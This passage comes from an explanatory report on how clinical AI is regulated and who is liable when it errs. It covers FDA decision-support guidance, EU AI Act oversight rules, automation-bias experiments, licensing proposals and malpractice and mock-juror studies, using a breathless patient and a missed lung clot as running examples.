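Other changes widened what counts as medical information and clarified that separate, occasional measurements do not usually count as a pattern. The FDA also advises companies to put the most useful information first to avoid overloading the doctor with detail.

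### One risk score

Suppose a clinic's software estimates a woman's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood level of BNP, which rises when the heart is under strain. These are separate measurements, so the software meets the conditions about data. It gives her doctor one figure, 18%. Although a single score is a specific output, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if one score is clinically appropriate and the doctor can review its basis.

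The doctor can check that the software has the right blood pressure. If it lists the woman as a non-smoker and she has a packet of cigarettes in her bag, the doctor can correct the record and recalculate the risk. But if the equation exaggerates the risk for everyone and the true figure is 12%, the doctor can't tell that from this patient. The doctor would need to know how the equation had performed in similar people, and few doctors will look that up between appointments. Independent review is therefore much better at finding errors in a patient's data than errors in the equation.

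If the company kept the same inputs and much the same mathematics but changed the period from ten years to 24 hours, the FDA would treat the software as a device, because the doctor would not have enough time to consider the basis of the score.

### One language-model recommendation

Now suppose the breathless man's doctor enters his notes into a language model. The output is that heart failure is the most likely cause, that she should also consider a clot or anaemia, and that he should stop taking ibuprofen.

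The notes contain a single pulse reading and no images, so the model's inputs are probably acceptable. They would not be if she uploaded the chest X-ray itself. The ranked list of diagnoses also counts as support. An output that listed only heart failure would not qualify for the new exception, because a clot is still a realistic possibility.

Independent review is the main obstacle. FDA officials said that a language model may meet this condition if it gives the clinician enough to review. That seems achievable for the advice on ibuprofen, because the model could cite a guideline that warns against such drugs in heart failure, and the doctor could check the guideline and ask the man what he takes. For the ranking of diagnoses, the company would have to describe the data behind the model and how well the model performs in patients like this one. Judging by the mammogram example, this would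 be hard to do for a general-purpose model, and the model's written explanation might leave out what led to the ranking.

The man is also in an emergency department and may have a clot in his lung. The FDA could well regard the decision as time-critical, and software intended for that use would then be a device no matter how well its output was explained. Software that gave the same reply about a patient with mild breathlessness at a routine appointment might not be a device.

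### Article 14: understand, question, override and stop

The EU's AI Act gives no comparable exemption to AI that explains itself. Article 14 requires companies to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 14*. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what the overseer should be able to do, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces much of the wording. The table applies this list to software that reads chest X-rays.

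| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean in a hospital |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and interpret its output correctly | Know that "no abnormality" does not rule out a clot |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on AI too much | Look at the X-ray before accepting "normal" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Change the report and order another test |
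| Interrupt the system safely | Stop automatic reporting and send every X-ray to a radiologist |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A radiologist who may override the system's report but has 20 seconds for each image arguably lacks that support, even if the company has provided controls for overriding it.

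Nothing in the table requires a person to review every result before it takes effect, so these abilities do not amount to having a human in the loop. The Act does require two people to confirm a match made by some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, so its drafters could have required individual checks here too. Article 14 therefore appears to allow software to clear normal X-rays by itself, provided somebody competent monitors it and can intervene.

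The Act mentions automation bias but not automation neglect. A doctor who dismisses most of a system's correct warnings is exercising her power to override it, and Article 14 does not specifically require that she be reminded that this may harm patients. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, because over-reliance depends on both the design of a system and the setting in which people use it. The paper adds that a duty to make people aware of a bias is difficult to enforce. A court would find it much harder to establish what a radiologist was thinking than whether a company had written a warning.

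### How Article 14 fits with the device rules

Medical AI in the EU already has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation or the equivalent rules for laboratory tests. An independent organisation called a notified body assesses devices above the lowest risk levels before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, a medical device that needs this assessment is high-risk if it is an AI system or uses one as a safety component, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026).

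The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system already on the market by then will come under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although separate provisions cover systems intended for public authorities. In 2030, a private clinic could therefore still be using an older X-ray program that Article 14 has never covered.

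The Omnibus may also reduce what the Act adds to the device rules. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU may limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where product law already protects people at least as well, as long as overall protection does not fall. The purpose is to avoid duplication, according to the recital on EUR-Lex, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to settle the details. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) notes that machinery received a full exemption from direct application of the Act, while medical devices got only this more limited mechanism.

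A separate proposal from December 2025 would amend the device rules and put some software in a lower risk class, Mondaq reports. Software that no longer needed a notified body would presumably stop being high-risk under this part of the AI Act. The proposal could therefore remove the duty of human oversight for that software without amending Article 14.

### Do reasons help clinicians catch errors?

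*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this point, which predates both the AI Act and the current US guidance. The researchers gave 457 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model deliberately biased, for example, to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

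| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Explanations recovered only about 2.3 of the percentage points lost to the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Lack of time does not easily explain the failure, since the clinicians were answering a survey and had no patients waiting.

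The study does not directly test the US exception, because software that analyses X-rays is a device whether or not it gives reasons for its output. A heat map also gives a doctor little basis for disputing the model's conclusion. It may show that the lower left lung influenced the result, but not why the model classified the shadow there as pneumonia.

Chanda and colleagues' study of the dermatology system CORA comes closer to what the FDA recommends, because doctors could read the sources behind each answer. Their figures can be rearranged to compare how often doctors who had disagreed with CORA switched to its answer.

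| Doctor's view of the sources | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right | Adopted CORA's answer when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supports CORA | 77% | 65% (15 of 23) |
| None supports CORA | 34% | 8% (2 of 25) |

When a source seemed to support CORA, the gap between right and wrong answers narrowed from 26 points to 12. It should have widened if reading the sources had helped doctors tell good advice from bad. The numbers are small, but a doctor can evidently review the basis of a recommendation and still accept a mistake.

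Article 14 relies on the overseer's awareness and understanding, but neither fully protected clinicians in two other recent experiments. In one, doctors who had taken a course on AI still scored lower with flawed ChatGPT advice than with sound advice. In the other, by Jabbour and colleagues (2025), clinicians who had confirmed what "the model defers to you" meant still left more conditions untreated when they saw that message than when they worked without AI.

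Explanations can still be useful despite these results. In the risk-score example, a list of inputs would let the doctor correct the patient's smoking history at once. But regulators should not treat an explanation as proof that someone will catch errors. The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their software meets the independent-review condition, but officials said in March that they had no specific recommendations for that testing. A planted-error test, like the one for sign-off, could compare doctors who see the explanation with doctors who see only the recommendation.

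### Licensing AI like a clinician

Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will soon provide the best care, but in May 2026 they and Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania proposed in JAMA that autonomous clinical AI should require a licence. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) reports that their proposal starts from a tightening supply of doctors and growing demand for care. They define autonomous clinical AI as systems that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. An explanation of such a system's reasons does not protect patients if no clinician reads it.

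The proposal builds on one that Bressman, Shachar and colleagues published in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025, according to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. Penn LDI reports that Bergman and his colleagues consider a licence especially important for AI that sets its own goals, plans the steps and carries them out unsupervised. Rittenberg (2025), in an editorial on the earlier proposal, agrees that existing rules can adequately cover many single-purpose tools. Generative AI is harder to fit into those rules because one model can do many kinds of work, may change over time, and makes mistakes that resemble human lapses of knowledge or judgement. The licence is modelled on the oversight of advanced practitioners, such as nurse practitioners, and could replace or supplement FDA clearance.

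A nurse practitioner passes examinations, treats patients under supervision, and then works within a legally defined scope of practice. Suppose a company applied for a similar licence for AI that treats urinary infections at an online clinic. The stages might look like this:

1. **Examination:** the AI works through unpublished cases, including some that it should refuse to treat.
2. **Supervised practice:** doctors approve every prescription and record each disagreement. They later move to checking a sample, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals.
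3. **Limited licence:** the AI may treat otherwise healthy adults with typical symptoms, but has to pass pregnant patients and anyone with a fever to a clinician.
4. **Continued supervision:** a named clinician reviews samples and complaints, and the licensing board can narrow or suspend the licence.

This would assess the AI's work over time better than a single approval before sale does. It would also let a regulator extend the AI's scope gradually as evidence accumulated.

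The comparison with people has weaknesses. An examination for nurses can leave a great deal untested because anyone who passes it can also be expected to notice, for example, that a patient is too confused to answer. An AI system might score higher and still miss this. A company can also replace the model overnight, so the board would have to decide which updates required a new examination.

Scale is a more serious difficulty. If a doctor sees 4,000 patients a year and a gap in her knowledge harms one in 2,000, she harms two patients a year. An AI system with the same gap would harm 1,000 people if it saw two million. But a fault that harms 1,000 people is easier to detect than one that harms two, provided somebody collects the evidence, and the company that makes the system can correct every copy at once.

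US states license clinicians separately, so 50 boards might reach different conclusions about the same software. Many boards would also need expertise they now lack. A national licence would avoid this but would be more like FDA clearance.

The hardest question is probably how broad the licence should be. An AI licensed only for urinary infections would be easy to examine, but existing device rules could cover the same task. The proposal would be most useful for AI that handles whatever a patient brings, though an examination or supervised period could cover only a small share of those situations. A board could start with narrow licences and widen them, but it would learn little about how an AI handles chest pain from its success with urinary infections.

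### Assessing the parts or the whole pathway

The FDA applies its conditions to each software function separately. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis can fall under the new exception, but one that also analyses the image is a device. If a product contains both kinds of function, the FDA applies a separate policy when it assesses the device function. This approach suits dividing work by step, because each function can get scrutiny that matches its risks. However, an error can pass from one function to the next.

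Suppose FDA-cleared software wrongly reports that the breathless man's heart is of normal size. A second program copies the result into a summary, and a language model then ranks heart failure third. Under the guidance, results from an authorised device generally count as medical information when people use them as the labelling directs. The later programs may therefore meet the conditions even though they pass on a mistake. When the doctor reviews the basis for the ranking, she reads "normal heart size", which seems a good reason for it. To find the error, she would have to go back two steps to the X-ray.

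EU law also works mainly product by product. A notified body assesses a device for the purpose its manufacturer states, and Article 14 requires oversight of each high-risk system. If one company sold the whole sequence as a single product, the assessment could cover it. But if a hospital combined products from three companies, each product could have a competent overseer and there might still be nobody responsible for testing the combination. Similarly, when work is divided by case, a sorting rule built into the software is part of the product, but one the hospital adds later may get no outside assessment.

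A licence could cover more of the pathway, perhaps everything from the patient's first message to the prescription. It would cover less if a licensed AI took the history and a doctor chose the treatment. One board would have approved the AI and another the doctor, but neither would have approved the handover between them, where a painkiller can go unmentioned.

A hospital can test the handovers itself, whatever the regulator has approved. It could take past cases, plant an error at the first step, such as a wrong heart measurement or a missing drug, and run the cases through the entire sequence with the clinicians who normally oversee it. The hospital would learn more about its oversight from the number of errors that reached the treatment plan than from separate approvals for each product.

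## Who answers for harm when a decision was shared with AI

Oversight rules apply before anyone is hurt. After a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide who pays, and the answer depends partly on how the hospital divided the clinical decision between AI and its doctors.

Suppose the breathless man does have a clot in his lung. He has a CT scan (X-ray images that show the body in slices), the report records no clot, and he goes home without treatment. Two days later he collapses and survives with permanent heart damage.

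### One missed clot and three designs

In one version of events, software marks the clot, but the radiologist takes it for a blurred patch of the image and dismisses the mark. The man's most obvious claim is for negligence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that a patient in the US or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. The argument here would be about whether the radiologist breached her duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Missing a clot is not negligent in itself, because careful radiologists miss some.

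Countries differ in how their courts decide whether a doctor was negligent. An American jury listens to experts hired by each side and decides which to believe. German courts usually appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive. English courts use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, under which a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did.

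The radiologist might well find such support. At the pooled accuracy given earlier for clot-detecting software, 1,000 scans that included 50 clots would produce 44 correct marks and 133 false ones. About three quarters of the marks would be false, but she will still have to explain why she thought this one was.

A clinician who loses a negligence case may not have to pay the damages herself. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. The court still has to find the employee at fault first.

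If the software instead misses the clot and the radiologist agrees with it, the man can bring the same claim against her. The software's mistake is no defence if a careful radiologist would have seen the clot. If the clot was so faint that most of her colleagues would have missed it too, his claim should fail. He could then sue the hospital, which owes him a duty of its own. It may have broken that duty if, for example, it never trained its radiologists in what the software tends to miss. He could also sue the software's maker.

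In the last version, the software clears the scan under a sorting rule and no radiologist sees it. A court has no radiologist's reading to compare with what a careful radiologist would have reported, and the emergency doctor who relied on the report was following the hospital's instructions. The man's best argument may be about the hospital's criteria for delegating scans to the software. If the hospital let the software clear scans regardless of how strongly the doctor suspected a clot, it ignored the fact that a "normal" result is far less reliable in patients who are likely to have a clot.

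But the criteria may have been sensible. The software was bound to miss some clots, and the man's may have been one of them. In that case nobody was careless, the software performed as its maker promised, and he could be left without compensation. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham that might help him, in which clinicians and software companies would pool the risk through insurance. The eye-screening company that insured itself against wrong results took a step in this direction.

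### When software counts as a product

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Proving this for AI can require expensive experts, because the software is hard to inspect and usually depends on other systems.

Lawton and colleagues see further obstacles in the UK. Software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows a 1985 EU directive. Courts judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so a faulty update a year later is irrelevant. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

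The EU has replaced its old product liability directive with Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if an update or the software's continued learning caused it while the manufacturer still controlled the product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

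These changes address most of the obstacles Lawton and colleagues describe, though the defence based on the state of knowledge largely remains. They would help the man most if an update had made the software worse at finding clots, and much less if the software missed his clot while performing as advertised, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive does not cover negligence claims, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on proving fault in AI cases in 2025.

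### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so there are few verdicts to study. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues instead asked more than 1,300 members of the public to read about two lawsuits and act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment. In one lawsuit, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

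The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story. One did not mention AI, and the others varied what the AI found and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | About a third |
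| AI found the bleeding | Nearly three-quarters |

In the remaining version, the AI found the bleeding and participants learned how often its alarms were false. Brown University reports that knowing the error rates made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. When the AI was right, the share of jurors who blamed her was about 17 percentage points higher than in the version without AI. When the AI was also wrong, the share was about 6 points lower than without AI. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that this second difference was not significant. So AI can make a radiologist look worse to jurors without protecting her much, unless they also hear how often the AI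 makes mistakes.

Hindsight may be part of the explanation. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. It is worse for a radiologist if an AI marked the abnormality before the harm occurred and she dismissed the mark. Jurors do not see the other marks she dismissed that week, most of which may have been false.

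*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint, reports a follow-up experiment that varied what the radiologist did. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who comes to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Doctors give a drug that dissolves clots, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without AI and then with it.

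With one reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) with two readings. The difference of 22 points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33) is unlikely to be chance. A hospital could take this as a reason to have radiologists record their own interpretation first, which also limits automation bias. However, the second reading takes time and did not help the patient in the story. It could become another formality if a hospital adopted it mainly to look careful in court.

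In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that if these attitudes make disagreeing with AI legally dangerous, radiologists will tend to agree with it even when they think it is wrong. He adds that patients then go through unnecessary scans and worry, and everyone pays for the extra tests.

These experiments are good evidence of how people first react to a written story, but real jurors hear experts argue and then deliberate together. Participants also judged only the radiologist, so the results cannot show how a jury would divide the blame if the hospital and the software company were also defendants.

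### Following unusual advice

Choosing a treatment differs from missing something on a scan because AI may recommend a treatment most doctors would not give. Legal scholars had worried that doctors would ignore good but unusual advice because they could be sued for departing from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults, and Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new participants, including German doctors.

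Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about the dose of chemotherapy. Depending on the version, the AI recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

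| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US public | German public | German doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.1 as 60.07, but its other figures show what it should be.)

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made little difference to their judgement. This is reassuring for a doctor who wants to follow AI advice that departs from the guidelines, and the German doctors' ratings are especially relevant because German courts rely on medical experts. The differences are small, though, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also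 excluded nearly half of the US participants for failing attention checks or not finishing.

Both sets of experiments suggest that doctors face the greatest legal risk when they reject AI advice that matches what other doctors would have done and their own decision turns out to be wrong.

### The clinician as a liability sink

The worry that pathologists could become "liability sinks" came up earlier, in the discussion of bowel biopsies. The term is from Lawton and colleagues, who compare the clinician to a heat sink, a piece of metal that draws heat away from a machine. They criticize the common design in which AI makes a recommendation and a clinician either accepts it or replaces it with her own decision.

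One example is a system that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, because she has never seen the data behind it. Its advice may also make her doubt her own assessment. Yet guidance from NHS England, which runs England's health service, requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

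If the patient is harmed, his lawyers will look for the easiest claim to win. Suing the clinician takes less evidence than suing the software company, and vicarious liability lets the patient recover damages from her employer. She could ask the company to contribute, but she would have to prove that it was liable, which is what deterred the patient from suing it. Her hospital's contract with the company may also rule out a contribution. So the people who chose the software's data, design and threshold may never have to defend those choices.

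Besides facing financial consequences, doctors involved in serious errors can develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Many recover partly by working out what went wrong and changing how they practise. Lawton and colleagues point out that this is hardly possible when nobody can explain the AI's mistake, and that the doctor may learn only to switch the AI off.

The article argues from the law and from incentives, and cites no judgment in which a court blamed a clinician for an AI's error. In principle, the standard of care should protect a clinician if no careful doctor could have found the mistake, because she was not negligent. But a jury may not recognize this, or her hospital may settle before a court decides the case. The mock trials partly support this concern, since half of the participants still blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleeding.

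The argument is much weaker when the clinician had the time and information to catch the error, because approving the AI's output was then her own decision, even if a careless one.

### Six ways to give advice

The same group tried to find out which kinds of AI advice put clinicians in this position. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, report on the Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) project, in which experienced UK clinicians held mock consultations with actors. Diabetes specialists had to decide whether to start insulin, and obstetric clinicians whether to advise a caesarean section. Each clinician saw three patients, with three arrangements drawn at random from six:

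- no AI
- a bare recommendation
- relevant information, such as the risk that the womb would tear, with no recommendation
- a recommendation together with such information
- two versions in which the AI talked to the patient itself, one designed for efficiency and the other for quality

The AI was a mock-up that only appeared to work, which let the researchers control what it recommended.

Clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. The information saved them from looking up figures they could not remember, and they could show the numbers to the patient. Recommendations bothered them because they saw the question as a matter of degree, not a yes or no, and because they could not tell whether the AI's answer allowed for what the patient wanted. One obstetric clinician complained that the AI had not taken into account a woman's trauma from her last delivery.

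Clinicians found it harder when they disagreed with the AI. In an earlier survey by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, 54% of doctors said they would be confident ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. But clinicians who disagreed with the AI in the consultations described second-guessing themselves, feeling guilty and losing confidence for the rest of the appointment. One discussed a patient whose scar from an earlier caesarean ruled out a vaginal birth. She said that if she got that decision wrong, experts would conclude that the AI had unsettled her, and "it would be my fault".

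Nearly all clinicians and patient representatives agreed that the clinician would be liable. The actors mostly did not mind which tools the doctor used. Some patient representatives feared they would lose confidence in both the doctor and the machine if the two disagreed.

The white paper makes seven recommendations. AI should give clinicians information instead of recommendations, at least until lawmakers reform product liability. Until then, hospitals should hold back systems that recommend treatments. Companies should train clinicians in what a tool is for, which patients it was tested on and what its thresholds are. Nobody should treat AI as a senior colleague, so clinicians need guidance that lets them disagree with it. Clinicians should be free to decide whether to tell patients that AI was involved. Companies should design tools with the people who will use them, and give those users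 neither too much information nor too little.

The first recommendation is close to what Sokol and colleagues wanted for sepsis, but the evidence for it shows only that clinicians preferred information, not that they made better decisions with it. A wrong figure for the risk of a torn womb could mislead a doctor as badly as a wrong recommendation, and would be harder to dispute. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, belongs to an organisation that defends doctors against negligence claims, so the project's focus on how AI affects doctors is unsurprising.

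The link to product liability also means the advice should vary by country. The new EU directive does not apply in the UK, so if the main objection to AI recommendations is that companies escape liability for them, that objection will soon be weaker in Germany than in England.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

The white paper calls for guidance on disagreement but doesn't specify what a doctor should do when it happens. The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel had proposed a rule in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022). A doctor makes her diagnosis and compares it with the AI's, then goes ahead if they agree or asks another doctor if they don't.

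They reason that a doctor who goes against a second opinion owes an explanation. She can argue the point with a colleague, and either of them may change their mind, but she needs another person for this when the second opinion comes from a system that cannot defend its reasons. The rule would keep most of AI's efficiency because people would have to give second opinions only in disputed cases.

Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand replied in *Agree to disagree* (2022) that a doctor who agrees with AI needs good reasons as much as one who disagrees, because agreement does not show that either the doctor or the AI is right.

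This objection matters when the doctor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 900 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 180 cases and are both wrong in 10. If their errors overlap, they might both be wrong in 50 cases and disagree in only 100. Under the rule, fewer cases would then go to a second doctor, and five times as many errors would get through. Automation bias would have this effect, because a doctor who has seen the AI's answer is more likely to share its mistake.

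Kempt and Nagel's rule therefore works best if the doctor records her opinion before she sees the AI's. A hospital could partly answer Jongsma and Sand's objection by also sending a second doctor a random sample of the cases where the doctor and the AI agreed. Checking 50 of the 900 such cases in the second example would find about three shared errors on average, enough to notice a problem over several months.

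The rule also has a legal advantage, because a radiologist who dismissed a correct mark after consulting a colleague can show that another competent doctor agreed. But with the clot-detecting software, a hospital would need a second radiologist to review most of the 133 false marks per 1,000 scans, and it may have bought the software because it was short of radiologists.

### What patients and doctors expect

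Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, asked who should be responsible if AI contributed to a mistake. They surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a hospital in Liège, Belgium, and then interviewed 16 patients and 11 doctors at length. The survey described a tool that would use blood tests, medical history and an MRI scan to assess whether a man needed a biopsy.

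Most patients thought AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% wanted it used in their own care, while 45% were unsure and 10% were unwilling. About half of those who were unsure or unwilling were highly concerned about accountability, and slightly more were highly concerned about losing human contact.

In the interviews, patients consistently wanted a doctor to be responsible, and they were more forgiving of a doctor's mistake than of an AI's. This seemed to be because a doctor is someone they can identify and who can explain what happened, not because they thought doctors were more accurate.

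The doctors agreed that responsibility stayed with them, but they were unhappy about answering for software they could neither design nor control. One radiologist said that if radiologists had to supervise everything and remain responsible, the software was "not worth the money". He wanted developers to take responsibility but did not expect them to.

The participants were a small group of mostly retired men who trusted their hospital, and few had knowingly encountered AI in their care. The researchers also note that how they asked about responsibility may have encouraged participants to focus on the doctor. A patient who has just learned that he will get no compensation because his doctor was not at fault might view the manufacturer differently.

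Doctors elsewhere are less certain about who is liable. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, they disagreed about whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable for bad advice. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled four surveys and estimated that 38% of staff worried about accountability for a wrong diagnosis, but the surveys' individual figures ranged from 12% to 85%. General practitioners in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a UK survey, feared that patients would sue them for not ordering every test a chatbot had suggested.

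### Whether one person must answer for the decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard think the doctor should answer for harm from a decision shared with AI, for reasons beyond who pays. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosing from written cases and records, but their claim concerns management, where the problem is choosing which risks a particular patient should take.

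A trial may show that one treatment is best on average, but a particular patient may have three other illnesses, or may care more about staying at home than about living as long as possible. Good doctors often depart from the textbook answer for such reasons, and Parsons and Rodman argue that somebody must answer for the departure. They define accountability as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows", and think it is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out. AI has no such stake, whereas a doctor who expects to see the patient again will think harder about what happens if things go badly.

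The condition about reasoning supports Lawton and colleagues' argument. A doctor who signs off an AI's plan in one minute has not reasoned about it, so calling her accountable gives the patient little more than her name. A hospital that wants her to be accountable in this sense has to give her time to reason about the plan.

The condition about having a stake is more doubtful. Fear of being blamed or sued can make a doctor more careful, but it can also lead her to act against the patient's interests by ordering a scan that an AI suggested and she thinks is pointless. A company can also have a stake. If it had to compensate every patient whose clot its software missed, it would have a strong reason to find more clots.

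Medicine already divides responsibility in this way for laboratory tests. If a laboratory reports a potassium level of 6.1, it answers for the accuracy of that result, and the doctor answers for ordering the test and for what she does about the result. She is still considered accountable for her part, even though she did not reason about the measurement. Institutions could presumably answer for an AI's reading of a retinal photograph as they do for a blood test.

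In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) present a theory of how companies divide work when AI agents can assemble services from many suppliers. They argue that dividing the work does not by itself divide the responsibility. An outside supplier can take over part of a service if the output is cheap to verify and responsibility for it can pass to someone else. Otherwise, the organisation that uses the output has to keep control of the evidence, the review and the sign-off. Many services have parts of each kind.

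The eye-screening result does fairly well on both counts, because specialists can grade the same eye and the maker has insured its reading. A plan for the breathless man does badly, because checking it means going through the whole case again and no supplier could promise that it suits his wishes. The theory is untested, but it suggests that Parsons and Rodman are right about management, though not about every part of a medical decision.

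For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) questioned 19 data scientists and 61 intensive-care doctors and nurses. They conclude that clinicians should hold full accountability only for AI that they can interpret, predict and control. Where clinicians cannot do this and the AI is less reliable than a person, the hospital should either not use it or move accountability to somebody else. If the AI is at least as reliable as a person, they suggest considering full automation. One of the data scientists said that AI would never prescribe drugs without a human because it does not take legal liability. That reasoning would keep a doctor involved to bear the liability, even if her involvement did not make the prescription safer.

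Dividing responsibility has its own weakness, because a patient can be harmed even when every part works as specified. Laboratories have the same problem, since an analyser can measure a sample accurately when the tube has the wrong patient's name on it. Suppose that this time one program finds the man's clot and a second works out the right dose of an anti-clotting drug. A third had recorded "no regular medicines" in his history, because that was what he typed. He keeps taking ibuprofen and bleeds badly from his stomach, and each company can show that its program worked as specified.

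Somebody has to answer for how the parts fit together. Parsons and Rodman would hold the patient's doctor responsible, which is fair if she had the chance to ask him about painkillers. If the hospital arranged the work so that she never had that chance, it is fairer to hold the hospital responsible. The hospital could agree in advance to compensate the patient and then recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault, so that he would not have to find out which program failed before being paid.
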